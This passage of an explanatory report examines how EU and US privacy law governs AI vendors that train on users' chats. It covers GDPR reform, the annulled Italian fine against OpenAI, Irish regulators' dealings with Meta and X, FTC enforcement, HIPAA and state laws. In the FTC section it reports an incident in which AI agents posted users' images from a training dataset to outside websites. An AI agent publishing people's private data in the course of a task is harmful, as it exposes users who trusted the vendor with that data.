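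It is right about the safeguards, but the claim that AI processing would automatically be lawful goes too far if, as Cornelißen reports, the balancing test remains. The European Trade Union Committee for Education (ETUCE) makes a more careful version of the argument about the leaked September draft in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026). It warns that a special article for AI could create a presumption that such processing is valuable to society, and so tilt each balancing test in the company's favour. It also objects that the draft dropped the Commission's protections for children, data minimisation and transparency.

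Supporters have a reasonable case that the new article would add legal certainty, because it would settle whether developers may rely on legitimate interest, as they already do. Barczentewicz, who favours the reform, argues that training on web-scale data inevitably picks up some sensitive data, so a law that ignores this is unrealistic. But he also describes the Commission's proposal as a bargain in which developers would get a clear legal basis and individuals an unconditional right to object. In October the Council restored the legal basis but not the unconditional right to object. The argument that sensitive data are unavoidable also applies less well to chats, since a vendor can ask its own users for permission.

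Other parts of the Council's position would affect the worker too. Companies could more easily refuse access requests that they consider unfounded or excessive, though it is not clear how much more easily. They would have to report a data breach to the regulator only if it was likely to pose a high risk, and would have 96 hours instead of 72. The definition of personal data would keep its wording, as White also reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. But under a new article, data with the names replaced would not count as personal for an outside company that can't identify the people. A research firm that received "anonymous" chats from a vendor might then have no GDPR duties towards the worker.

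Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Germany's vote was not a defence of privacy in AI training. In September, noyb's *KI* (2026) published German proposals that noyb said would have gone further and restricted people's rights to obtain information and corrections from AI companies.

The Council's position is a mandate for negotiations and doesn't change anyone's rights yet. Talks can't begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position. A joint draft report from two of its committees in June largely preserved the GDPR's safeguards for people's rights, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that members have since tabled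 more than 1,000 amendments. In early October, Stroebele Romero (2026) described the political camps as still far apart in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Parliament and the Council must then agree on a single text, and until it takes effect, a vendor must answer the worker's request under the present rules.

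## Has the GDPR been enforced against AI vendors?

If a vendor mishandles a request about the hospital letter, the office worker can complain to a data protection authority, which can investigate the vendor and fine it. By March 2026, European authorities had issued only one fine over the launch of a generative AI service, Italy's €15 million fine against OpenAI. A court in Rome annulled it that month without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. Authorities have had more success with temporary bans and negotiation, which have led companies to add opt-outs, pause training and drop plans to train on private messages. But no authority appears to have published an inspection of an AI vendor's deletion logs or training data.

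### Italy's case against OpenAI

On 20 March 2023, ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats. Ten days later, after press reports of the breach, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It conditionally suspended the ban in April, and OpenAI restored the service at the end of the month.

OpenAI responded to the ban within weeks by publishing a privacy notice, giving people a way to opt out of training and introducing age checks, according to Christakis in the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

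The Garante kept investigating and fined OpenAI in November 2024. It found that the company had not notified it of the breach, had described its use of data poorly in its privacy policy, and had launched without a way to check users' ages. OpenAI had also failed to run a public information campaign that the Garante ordered in April 2023. Along with the fine, the Garante ordered a six-month campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online.

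According to the judgment of the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), the Court of Rome, the Garante found that OpenAI had not shown that it identified a legal basis for training before it began processing people's data. This finding of a failure to prepare and document is narrower than many news reports suggested. It leaves open whether a legal basis could justify the training.

Dataconomy's *Italy slaps OpenAI with a €15M fine over GDPR breach in ChatGPT* (2024) reports that OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times the company's revenue in Italy during the period. That implies revenue of around €750,000. The comparison is not very persuasive, because the GDPR ties its maximum fines to a company's worldwide turnover. Christakis also questioned the amount, which was close to the €20 million penalty for Clearview AI, a company known for mass facial recognition,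 but he thought the violations were hard to dispute.

### Why the court annulled the fine

OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. Judge Damiana Colla accepted the first, that the Garante no longer had the power to decide the case, and did not examine the other nine. The outcome depended on the order of these events:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT with no establishment in the EU |
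| 20 March 2023 | The breach occurs |
| 24 March 2023 | OpenAI incorporates an Irish subsidiary |
| 30 March 2023 | The Garante imposes the temporary ban |
| 26 January 2024 | The Garante opens formal proceedings that could lead to a fine |
| 15 February 2024 | Ireland's DPC recognises the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment |
| 2 November 2024 | The Garante fines OpenAI |
| 18 March 2026 | The court annulls the whole decision |

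Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads cross-border cases against it. A company with no EU establishment has no lead authority, so each national authority can act against it. Judge Colla accepted that the Garante was entitled to open its case in January 2024 because OpenAI still had no EU establishment at the time.

The regulation doesn't specify what happens to a case if the company gains an EU establishment partway through. The judge therefore relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, which is influential but not binding. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already made a final decision. The Garante decided the case more than eight months after the DPC recognised the Irish subsidiary, so the judge concluded that the Garante should have sent it to Ireland.

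The Garante replied that it had sent Ireland the continuing violations and kept only those that had ended before February 2024. It pointed out that the EDPB had described its opinion as "mainly" about continuing violations. Judge Colla took "mainly" to mean that the opinion was not only about continuing violations.

She also objected on practical grounds that an authority would have to examine the substance of a case to find out whether the violation had ended, before anyone knew whether that authority was allowed to hear the case. Different authorities could then end up handling different parts of the same case.

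A national authority can act alone if a case affects people only in its own country, if it urgently needs to take provisional measures, or if the lead authority declines the case. The judge found that none of these exceptions applied. Italy could still use the urgency exception in future to impose another short ban on a company based in Ireland, but not an ordinary fine.

### Can Ireland take over?

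In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm presumes that Ireland's Data Protection Commission will now deal with the alleged violations. Christakis and Monga, in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), doubt that it can. They argue that the Commission's authority over OpenAI comes from the company's establishment in Ireland, so it may not cover conduct that ended before that establishment existed. In that case, nobody could punish OpenAI for what it did around the launch of ChatGPT.

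The breach is the clearest example. A company normally has 72 hours to report a breach, and PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) points out that this period ended before OpenAI incorporated its Irish subsidiary.

Judge Colla's reading of the EDPB opinion is defensible, but she did not explain how Ireland would gain power over the earlier conduct. A rule meant to give each company a single regulator may therefore leave a company with no regulator for its first months in Europe. Christakis and Monga suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may need to settle the question.

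In June 2026, PPC Land reported that the Garante could still appeal to Italy's highest court. By early December, there seemed to be no public report of an appeal or of an Irish decision on OpenAI. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) does not list an OpenAI inquiry among the new ones announced in 2025, although other European authorities had sent the commission their OpenAI files.

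In 2023 regulators in Spain, Poland, France and several German states also opened investigations of ChatGPT, and the EDPB set up a task force. The task force's report of May 2024 contained only preliminary views. Christakis recalls a representative of one authority saying, soon after the Italian fine, that its decision on OpenAI was ready and would appear imminently, but it had not appeared by March 2026.

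### How Ireland deals with Meta and X

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead authority for companies such as Google, Meta and X. It drafts a decision in each cross-border case and sends it to the other authorities concerned. If they object and cannot agree with the DPC, the European Data Protection Board decides. In January 2025 the EU's General Court confirmed that the board can also order the DPC to widen an investigation, which the DPC had resisted when told to examine how Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp use special category data.

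The DPC has mostly negotiated over AI training. In June 2024 it got Meta to pause a plan to train on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. During the pause of almost a year, the DPC asked the EDPB for the opinion on AI models that regulators now use. Meta resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, a better objection process, filters on the model's output and steps to de-identify the data. It also had to report to the DPC by October 2025, according to LexisNexis' *Irish DPC secures GDPR safeguards for Meta's EU/EEA LLM training* (2025).

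X was still using Europeans' public posts to train Grok in August 2024, when the DPC asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop this. It was the first time a lead authority had used such powers over AI. The case ended in September after X agreed to stop permanently, but only for posts from about three months of that year. In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into whether training Grok on public posts was lawful. The DPC was still gathering information at the end of 2025 and does not appear to have announced a decision since.

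LinkedIn also changed its plans after talks with the DPC. The Legal Wire's *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI training* (2025) reports that the company reduced the amount of data it would use, excluded users under 18 and added filters for sensitive information.

In 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) opened an inquiry into Google's training of an AI model, according to GRC Report's *Irish DPC Report Shows Continued AI Scrutiny, Record Fines, & Public Concern*.

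The Meta, X and LinkedIn cases mostly concerned material people had posted publicly. The DPC's latest action is closer to the worker's situation. In November 2026 it asked X to stop training on information about other people that Grok Bot, X's AI agent, had gathered, and X confirmed that it had paused. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* attributes this to Politico.

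On 4 December, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) revealed that several companies had planned to train on private messages reached through agents or similar tools, but had now promised not to (*DPC statement on AI agents*, 2026). The DPC called such training "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and said it breaks the GDPR. If the worker connects an email account to an assistant, this protection covers the manager's messages as well as the worker's own.

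Several companies have promised the DPC not to train on special category data, which includes health data, but its talks on the subject continue. The DPC did not name the companies in its statement, so the worker can't tell whether either promise covers a particular assistant.

### The Cologne ruling

The consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent order to stop Meta's AI training. The court refused on 23 May 2025, days before Meta planned to begin.

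After a brief examination, the judges thought that Meta had a legitimate interest in the training and no equally effective method that used less personal data. Users could object or make their posts private. On special category data, the court reasoned that people who post publicly about their own health have made that information public. It thought that if a post reveals something sensitive about another person, the GDPR's ban on processing such data would apply only once that person asked Meta to remove it.

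Meta won, but the ruling helps a chatbot vendor less. The worker showed the diagnosis to an assistant, not to the public, and could not have protected it by changing who can see a post. The court was also ruling on an urgent application, which courts decide without a full trial of the facts.

### DeepSeek and data sent to China

DeepSeek has no EU establishment and so no lead authority. About a dozen European authorities are investigating it separately, according to Christakis and Monga.

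Italy acted first, in January 2025, when its data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante then ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. The order was still in force in March 2026. It has kept DeepSeek largely out of the Italian market, but the Garante has little power over what a company with no presence in Italy does with data it already has.

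In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content. She said DeepSeek sent German users' data to China without showing that it would have equivalent protection there. EU law required Apple and Google to examine her report but let them decide whether to remove the app.

Under EDPB guidance, typing information directly into a foreign company's service is not a "transfer" in the GDPR's sense, which complicates Kamp's argument. Her complaint therefore also concerned DeepSeek passing the data to other companies in China that process it on DeepSeek's behalf.

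TikTok's case shows how hard it can be to establish where data go. During a long Irish inquiry, TikTok maintained that staff in China could view European users' data remotely but that it stored none there. In April 2025 it told the DPC that some of the data had been on Chinese servers. The DPC imposed its €530 million fine that month over the remote access. In July it opened a second inquiry, into the storage, and in November it inspected TikTok's offices. TikTok has appealed against the fine. By June 2026 the DPC was reconsidering its ban on the transfers after a court ruling, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026).

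The Rome judgment could also help DeepSeek. Christakis and Monga imagine the company opening a European office and getting it recognised a month before one of the dozen authorities issues a fine. By the court's reasoning, all the pending national cases would then have to move to the country DeepSeek had chosen.

### Failure or quiet success?

In March 2026, Christakis summed up Europe's formal decisions on the launch period of generative AI as "a lot of noise, one fine, zero survivors". That record explains why so much of the law remains uncertain. Regulators have published a great deal of guidance on training, but when a case ends in a pause or a private undertaking, it produces no ruling that other companies must follow. There is still no final decision on whether it is lawful to train on chats by default.

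Large fines are also less of a threat to companies than they appear, because they can be delayed or annulled. The DPC has fined companies of all kinds about €4.5 billion but had received barely €20 million by September 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). A court must confirm each Irish fine before it becomes payable, and companies can appeal. Across Europe, courts have annulled or are still considering about €2.8 billion of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced since 2018, according to PPC Land. Delayed fines may still be paid eventually. OpenAI, for instance, had to provide a guarantee for the full €15 million while its case continued.

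Noyb blames Ireland in particular, and has criticised the 2025 appointment of a former Meta lobbyist as one of the country's three data protection commissioners. The concern about independence is reasonable, but it does not explain the Italian case, in which the regulator imposed a fine and lost.

Christakis also credits regulators with what they have won without fines, which explains why products changed even though the formal cases failed. ChatGPT's users got an opt-out within weeks of the Italian ban, while the fine took another 19 months and no longer stands. He probably gives regulatory pressure too much credit for OpenAI's decision to set up in Europe, because the company incorporated its Irish subsidiary six days before the ban. But the bans and pauses clearly affected what companies did with people's data.

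The two accounts are compatible, and what regulators achieve through private negotiation may depend on their formal powers. OpenAI made its changes while it was shut out of Italy, and X gave in after the DPC went to court. If companies come to expect courts to annul most decisions, they will have less reason to agree to changes in private.

### What investigators can see

An authority can investigate for itself, while the worker has to rely on the vendor's own search. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, the authority can order the vendor to hand over any information the authority needs, audit the vendor, and get access to its premises, equipment and stored personal data. It could therefore compare a deletion log with the databases and backups, or search a training set for the wording of the letter.

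An Irish complaint against Yahoo shows how useful such records can be. A user found that emails containing medical information had disappeared and was dissatisfied with Yahoo's explanation. When the DPC took up the complaint, Yahoo gave the exact date of deletion, and its logs showed that the user had not signed in for more than a year. The DPC reprimanded Yahoo for explaining its deletion rules poorly.

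Few complaints lead to a formal decision. Of the 208 cross-border complaints that the DPC concluded in 2025, 163 ended in an agreed settlement and six in a decision. Complaints can also take years. In 2018 someone asked Meta for information in its databases that its download tools did not provide, much as the worker might ask an AI vendor for safety scores or training copies. The DPC issued its provisional findings in October 2025, and Meta challenged them in court two months later.

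Limited resources are part of the problem. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had 295 staff and about €29 million to spend in 2025, and its work also covers hospitals, schools and local councils. Linkomies writes in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* that AI now accounts for a quarter of the DPC's engagement with companies. Much of that engagement takes place before a product launches, when there are no deletion logs to inspect.

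The work regulators have made public so far mostly concerns documents and product design. The Garante examined OpenAI's privacy policy, age checks and legal reasoning. In April 2026, an Irish commissioner said the DPC can review how vendors balance their interests against users' rights (Newman, 2026, *AI models must apply 'balancing test' for GDPR reviews on legal basis*). Such a review would test a vendor's argument for training on chats, but not whether the vendor excluded the chats of people who had opted out.

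The DPC may have better evidence. Besides Meta's report, it required LinkedIn to report within five months on how well its safeguards were working. The DPC does not appear to have published either report. If they include test results, it could release those without exposing anyone's data, and users would then have more than the companies' word that the filters and opt-outs work.

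## What protects users under United States law?

No general federal law in the United States gives the office worker a right to see the vendor's copy of the hospital letter, have it erased or refuse to let the vendor train on it. The main federal safeguard is that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive people. A vendor can therefore break the law by breaking its own privacy policy, even if the same use of the letter would have been legal without the promise. The federal health privacy law seldom applies to a personal account. Some states offer more protection, and Washington State's health data law is probably the most useful to someone in the worker's position.

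### Congress and the SECURE Data Act

Bills for a general federal privacy law failed in 2022 and 2024, partly because lawmakers from California and other states did not want it to override their states' laws. House Republicans tried again in April 2026 with the SECURE Data Act. The bill would give people the right to access, correct, delete and transfer their personal data, and to opt out of targeted advertising and the sale of their data, according to Mayer Brown's *House Republicans Introduce Secure Data Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) reports that companies would also need consent to process sensitive data. The bill would override state laws on the same subjects, and only the FTC and state attorneys general could enforce it.

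Its general limit on data collection is weak, because a company could collect whatever is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for the purposes it discloses, and a vendor could disclose AI training as one of them. The consent rule might still protect the hospital letter. That would be a clear gain for people in the 28 states that had no general privacy law in June 2026, but people in the strictest states might lose more protection than they gained.

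The bill was still in committee in August, according to LegiScan's *SECURE Data Act* (2026). In September, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the privacy association IAPP called the chance of Congress passing a general privacy law in 2026 "vanishingly small" (Quinlan, *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, 2026).

### How breaking a promise becomes illegal

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices, and leaving out an important fact can be enough. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that people can't reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh that harm.

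If a vendor promises not to train on the chats of people who opt out, then trains on the worker's letter anyway, the promise is deceptive, even though no federal statute required the vendor to offer an opt-out. FTC staff made this point to AI companies in a January 2024 post, which covered promises in advertisements and online marketplaces as well as in privacy policies. The post also warned companies not to bury disclosures behind hyperlinks or in fine print. King and colleagues found that vendors often describe important practices only on secondary pages, so the warning is relevant to most of the industry.

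This approach protects users less when a vendor promises little. If the vendor's policy says that it "may" train on chats and keeps them "as long as necessary", the worker can hardly point to a false statement.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It obtains a binding order, often lasting 20 years, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation. Individuals can't sue under the FTC Act, but most states let them sue under state consumer protection laws.

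### Orders to destroy models

A company that trained on data unlawfully could delete the data and still benefit from the model. In several cases, the FTC has therefore sought deletion of the models as well.

| Case | What the FTC alleged | Penalty | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, a photo app (January 2021; final in May 2021) | It said face recognition was off unless users turned it on, but it was on by default for most of them; it also kept photos from deactivated accounts | None | Delete those photos, face data it had taken without consent, and the models it had built from users' photos |
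| Kurbo, a weight-loss app from WW, formerly Weight Watchers (March 2022) | It collected data from children as young as eight without proper parental permission | $1.5 million | Delete the data and destroy any algorithms derived from it |
| Amazon's Alexa (May 2023) | It kept children's voice recordings indefinitely and did not fully carry out deletion requests | $25 million | Delete inactive child accounts and certain recordings and location data; stop training on such data |

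The Everalbum case is the closest parallel to a chatbot vendor breaking a promise about training. NBC News reported in 2019 that the company used customers' photos to develop face recognition that it sold to others. The order gave Everalbum 90 days to destroy the models and required it to confirm under oath that it had. The public had only that statement to rely on, but because lying in it would have been perjury, it is stronger evidence than a claim on a help page.

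A separate law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, made the fines in the other two cases possible. It requires parental consent before a company collects data from children under 13. Amazon denied breaking the law. The FTC argued that the recordings gave Amazon valuable material for teaching Alexa to understand children, but the order covered the recordings and future training and did not require Amazon to scrap Alexa's existing models.

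That order is probably a better guide to what would happen to a leading AI vendor. Destroying a model that hundreds of millions of people use would be a drastic response to a few thousand wrongly included chats. The FTC might consider it if a vendor had systematically ignored opt-outs, but for one letter, the worker could expect at most deletion of the training copy and a ban on using it again.

### Quietly changed terms

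A vendor could also change its promise after collecting the data. In February 2024, FTC staff warned that it may be unfair or deceptive to start training on customers' data and tell them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to the terms. They cited a 2004 case against Gateway Learning, the seller of "Hooked on Phonics", and a 2023 case against a genetic testing company. The FTC alleged that both companies had changed their policies to share data more widely without telling customers whose data they already had.

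Anthropic's 2025 move to training by default would probably pass this test, because the company showed users the new terms and did not apply them to old chats unless users reopened them.

Both warnings date from the tenure of the previous chair, Lina Khan, and the agency has since changed its approach. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI* reports that at least three other AI posts by Khan's staff have disappeared from the agency's website. The law firm Proskauer writes that the commission now takes a more restrained view of its own authority. But staff posts never had the force of law, and the ban on deception they relied on has not changed.

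### The FTC and AI vendors since 2025

In September 2025 the FTC (2025) ordered seven companies to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions, including how they use or share personal information from conversations. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The inquiry is a study rather than an enforcement case, and it focuses on children and teenagers. The FTC does not appear to have published its findings.

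In 2026 the FTC turned to what AI companies claim. In July it proposed a policy under which developers would probably commit deception if they steered a model's answers towards goals that users don't expect, without disclosing it. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) objects that this would punish editorial choices that the First Amendment protects, and that the proposal identifies no deceived consumer. A vendor that trained on chats after promising not to would be a far more conventional target for enforcement. In August the FTC (2026) finalised orders making Cox Media Group and two other firms pay $930,000 in total over false claims about an AI marketing service called "Active Listening".

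The most relevant investigation began that autumn. According to Deutscher (2026), in *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks*, OpenAI had disclosed in late September that its AI agents posted ChatGPT users' images to outside websites on at least 53 occasions. The agents took the images from a training dataset that included consumers' prompts. These were stored files rather than images a model had memorised and reproduced, but the incident shows that data kept for training can leak. Someone who had photographed a hospital letter and left training switched on would have had reason to worry.

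This would be hard to call deceptive unless OpenAI had made a specific promise about protecting the images, because it tells users that it may train on them. An unfairness claim fits better. OpenAI could reply that users could have avoided the harm by opting out of training, but nobody choosing that setting had reason to expect an agent to publish their pictures.

By mid-October the FTC had issued civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, as Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop*. The subpoenas cover the companies' privacy policies, among other subjects, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* (2026). The FTC could therefore compare those policies with the companies' internal records, which no user can do. It has not announced a case against either company.

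### Why HIPAA usually doesn't apply

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) covers health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and the contractors that handle patients' information for them, but not everyone who holds medical information. The hospital must protect its own copy of the letter. If the worker uploads another copy to a personal ChatGPT account, HIPAA doesn't cover what OpenAI does with it, because OpenAI is working for the worker rather than the hospital. The employer's personnel file is normally outside HIPAA too, although disability law may limit who can see medical details in it.

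In July 2026 OpenAI launched features that let ChatGPT answer questions about users' medical records. Deutscher suggests that the FTC may be interested in these features because health data is subject to stricter rules. Those rules apply in a hospital, but a consumer app does not come under HIPAA when a patient chooses to connect their records to it.

But if the hospital or an insurer supplies the assistant, the vendor becomes a "business associate" under HIPAA and has to sign a business associate agreement. It may use patients' information only as the agreement and HIPAA allow, must secure it and report breaches, and must hold its subcontractors to the same rules. When the contract ends, it has to return or destroy the information if feasible. The US health department can investigate and fine the vendor directly, but patients can't sue under HIPAA.

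Even then, the vendor might be able to train on a de-identified version of the letter. If the agreement allows the vendor to de-identify records, it can do so by removing 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, most dates and record numbers, or by getting an expert to certify that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. HIPAA does not restrict what happens to the data after that. A patient using a hospital's assistant could ask whether the agreement allows de-identification.

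The FTC protects some health data that HIPAA doesn't cover. In 2023 it acted against GoodRx, a prescription discount service, and BetterHelp, an online counselling service, because they had shared health data for advertising after promising to keep it private. But in 2026 it rescinded a policy that required health apps and smart devices to warn users of breaches, according to Law360's *FTC Chucks Biden-Era Health App Breach Notification Rule*. Users must now rely more on state breach laws, some of which don't cover medical details.

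### California's rights and their gaps

Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, a worker who lives in the state can ask larger businesses, including the main AI vendors, what personal information they hold, get a copy and have it deleted. The business normally has 45 days to respond. The act also covers employees, so the worker could ask a large employer for the letter if the manager had pasted it into a company assistant.

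None of these rights specifically lets the worker refuse to have their chats used for training. The right to opt out applies when a company sells personal information or shares it for certain kinds of advertising, and a vendor that trains its own model on its users' chats does neither.

The right to limit the use of sensitive information looks more promising because it covers health data. But it applies only if the company uses the information for the purpose of inferring characteristics about the person. OpenAI says in its privacy policy that it does not process sensitive data for that purpose, which closely follows the legal wording of this limit on the right. A vendor can argue that training on a diagnosis teaches the model about language or medicine without inferring anything about the patient.

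The right to deletion covers only information that the business collected from the person making the request, so the doctor who signed the letter can't use it to remove what a developer scraped from the hospital's website. The act also excludes properly de-identified data and lets companies keep some information for security or for internal uses that customers would reasonably expect.

California has, however, gone further than the EU on one point. Since January 2025, the act has stated that personal information can exist in AI systems "capable of outputting" it. European regulators still disagree about whether a model's weights contain personal data, but a Californian whose phone number a model reproduces can cite the act. The legislature did not explain how a company should delete a phone number from billions of weights, and no court appears to have ruled on the question.

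Regulations in force since January 2026 also require companies to assess the risks of processing sensitive personal information. Companies have until the end of 2027 to assess practices that were already under way. California's privacy agency can ask to see the assessments and audit companies, but people can sue under the act only over certain data breaches. AB 2013, the state's training-data law, requires public summaries of that data but gives individuals no additional rights.

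### Washington and other states

Washington's My Health My Data Act, most of which took effect in March 2024, covers health data that HIPAA does not. A company needs consent to collect or use such data beyond what is necessary to provide the product a person asked for, and accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. The worker asked for an explanation of the hospital letter, not for a future model to be trained on it, so a training setting that is on by default seems hard to reconcile with the act. No court appears to have tested this argument against a chatbot vendor. Residents can also demand that a company delete their data from archives and backups, and they can sue.

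Most other state privacy laws require consent before a company processes data about a diagnosis, but only the state can enforce them. Since July 2026, Connecticut has required companies to disclose whether they use personal data to train large language models. Quinlan reports that new general privacy laws in Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alabama will take effect in 2027, and Vermont's in 2028.

The new chatbot laws mostly concern safety. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to disclose that the chatbots are not human and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. Utah's law on mental health chatbots, from May 2025, is more relevant to privacy because it bans selling users' messages and restricts sharing them. It covers products that act like a therapist, so it probably doesn't apply to general assistants.

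### Suing a vendor over its use of chats

Users have so far learned more from private lawsuits about how hard these cases are than about what vendors may do. In January 2025 a LinkedIn customer sued the company, alleging that it had disclosed private messages to train AI. The customer's lawyers withdrew the case nine days later, after LinkedIn showed them that it had not trained on the messages. Through the suit, the lawyers obtained evidence about training use that ordinary members could not get.

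In February 2025 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, let a wiretapping claim against Google go ahead. Callers to companies such as Verizon said that Google's AI software had listened to their customer-service calls without their consent. Judge Lin thought it was enough at that stage that Google was capable of training its models on the calls, whether or not it had done so. Other judges have wanted evidence of actual use, which is the hardest thing for a plaintiff to prove. If other judges adopt Judge Lin's approach, plaintiffs would no longer need that evidence, but only in cases where the AI company is an outsider to the conversation, unlike OpenAI when people use ChatGPT.

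Users who sue OpenAI have therefore tended to complain about who else saw their chats. One alleges that OpenAI disclosed her queries to Meta and Google. In August 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court in San Diego to dismiss her case, arguing that she had "consented to OpenAI's terms of use and privacy policy" (MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit*, 2026). In another proposed class action, two users allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy while "strangers" at outside companies reviewed millions of chats (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). OpenAI discloses on its help pages that contractors may read conversations, so the second case may depend on whether ordinary users would have found that disclosure.

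In a lawsuit filed on 13 October on behalf of two Hawaii children aged 12 and 16, a parent tries to avoid the problem of consent by arguing that OpenAI's terms are void for minors under California law. The complaint alleges that OpenAI drew out health information, family details, photos and voice recordings and trained models on them. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Federal Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs also want an equity stake in the company. If the argument succeeded, it would help teenagers but not the worker, who agreed to the terms as an adult. No court had ruled on any of these three cases against OpenAI when the reports appeared.

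The next day, eight states announced lawsuits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes them as coordinated but separate. The suits mainly allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safer than it was, especially for children. State attorneys general can use the same consumer protection laws against false claims about privacy.

### How this compares with the GDPR

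| | GDPR | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Default rule | A vendor needs a legal basis to train on chats, and a further exception for health data | A vendor may train on chats unless a specific law or its own promise prevents it |
| Individual rights | Anyone in the EU can ask for access or erasure, or object to training | Rights depend on the state, and many people have none |
| Ability to inspect | Authorities can demand records, audit companies and enter their premises | The FTC can demand documents and testimony, and can order regular outside assessments; people who sue can seek records |

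The US and European default rules differ less in practice than their wording suggests, because European regulators have yet to decide whether vendors may train on chats by default. Europeans clearly have stronger individual rights. A worker in a US state without a privacy law can only use the download and delete buttons the vendor provides.

The American system is stronger than its reputation. Private plaintiffs got a court to order OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and the FTC has made companies destroy models, which no European authority appears to have done to an AI vendor. But someone first needs grounds to sue or investigate. An American worker's best grounds would usually be a specific promise that turned out to be false, so it helps to save a copy of the privacy policy and a screenshot of the training setting on the day of the upload.
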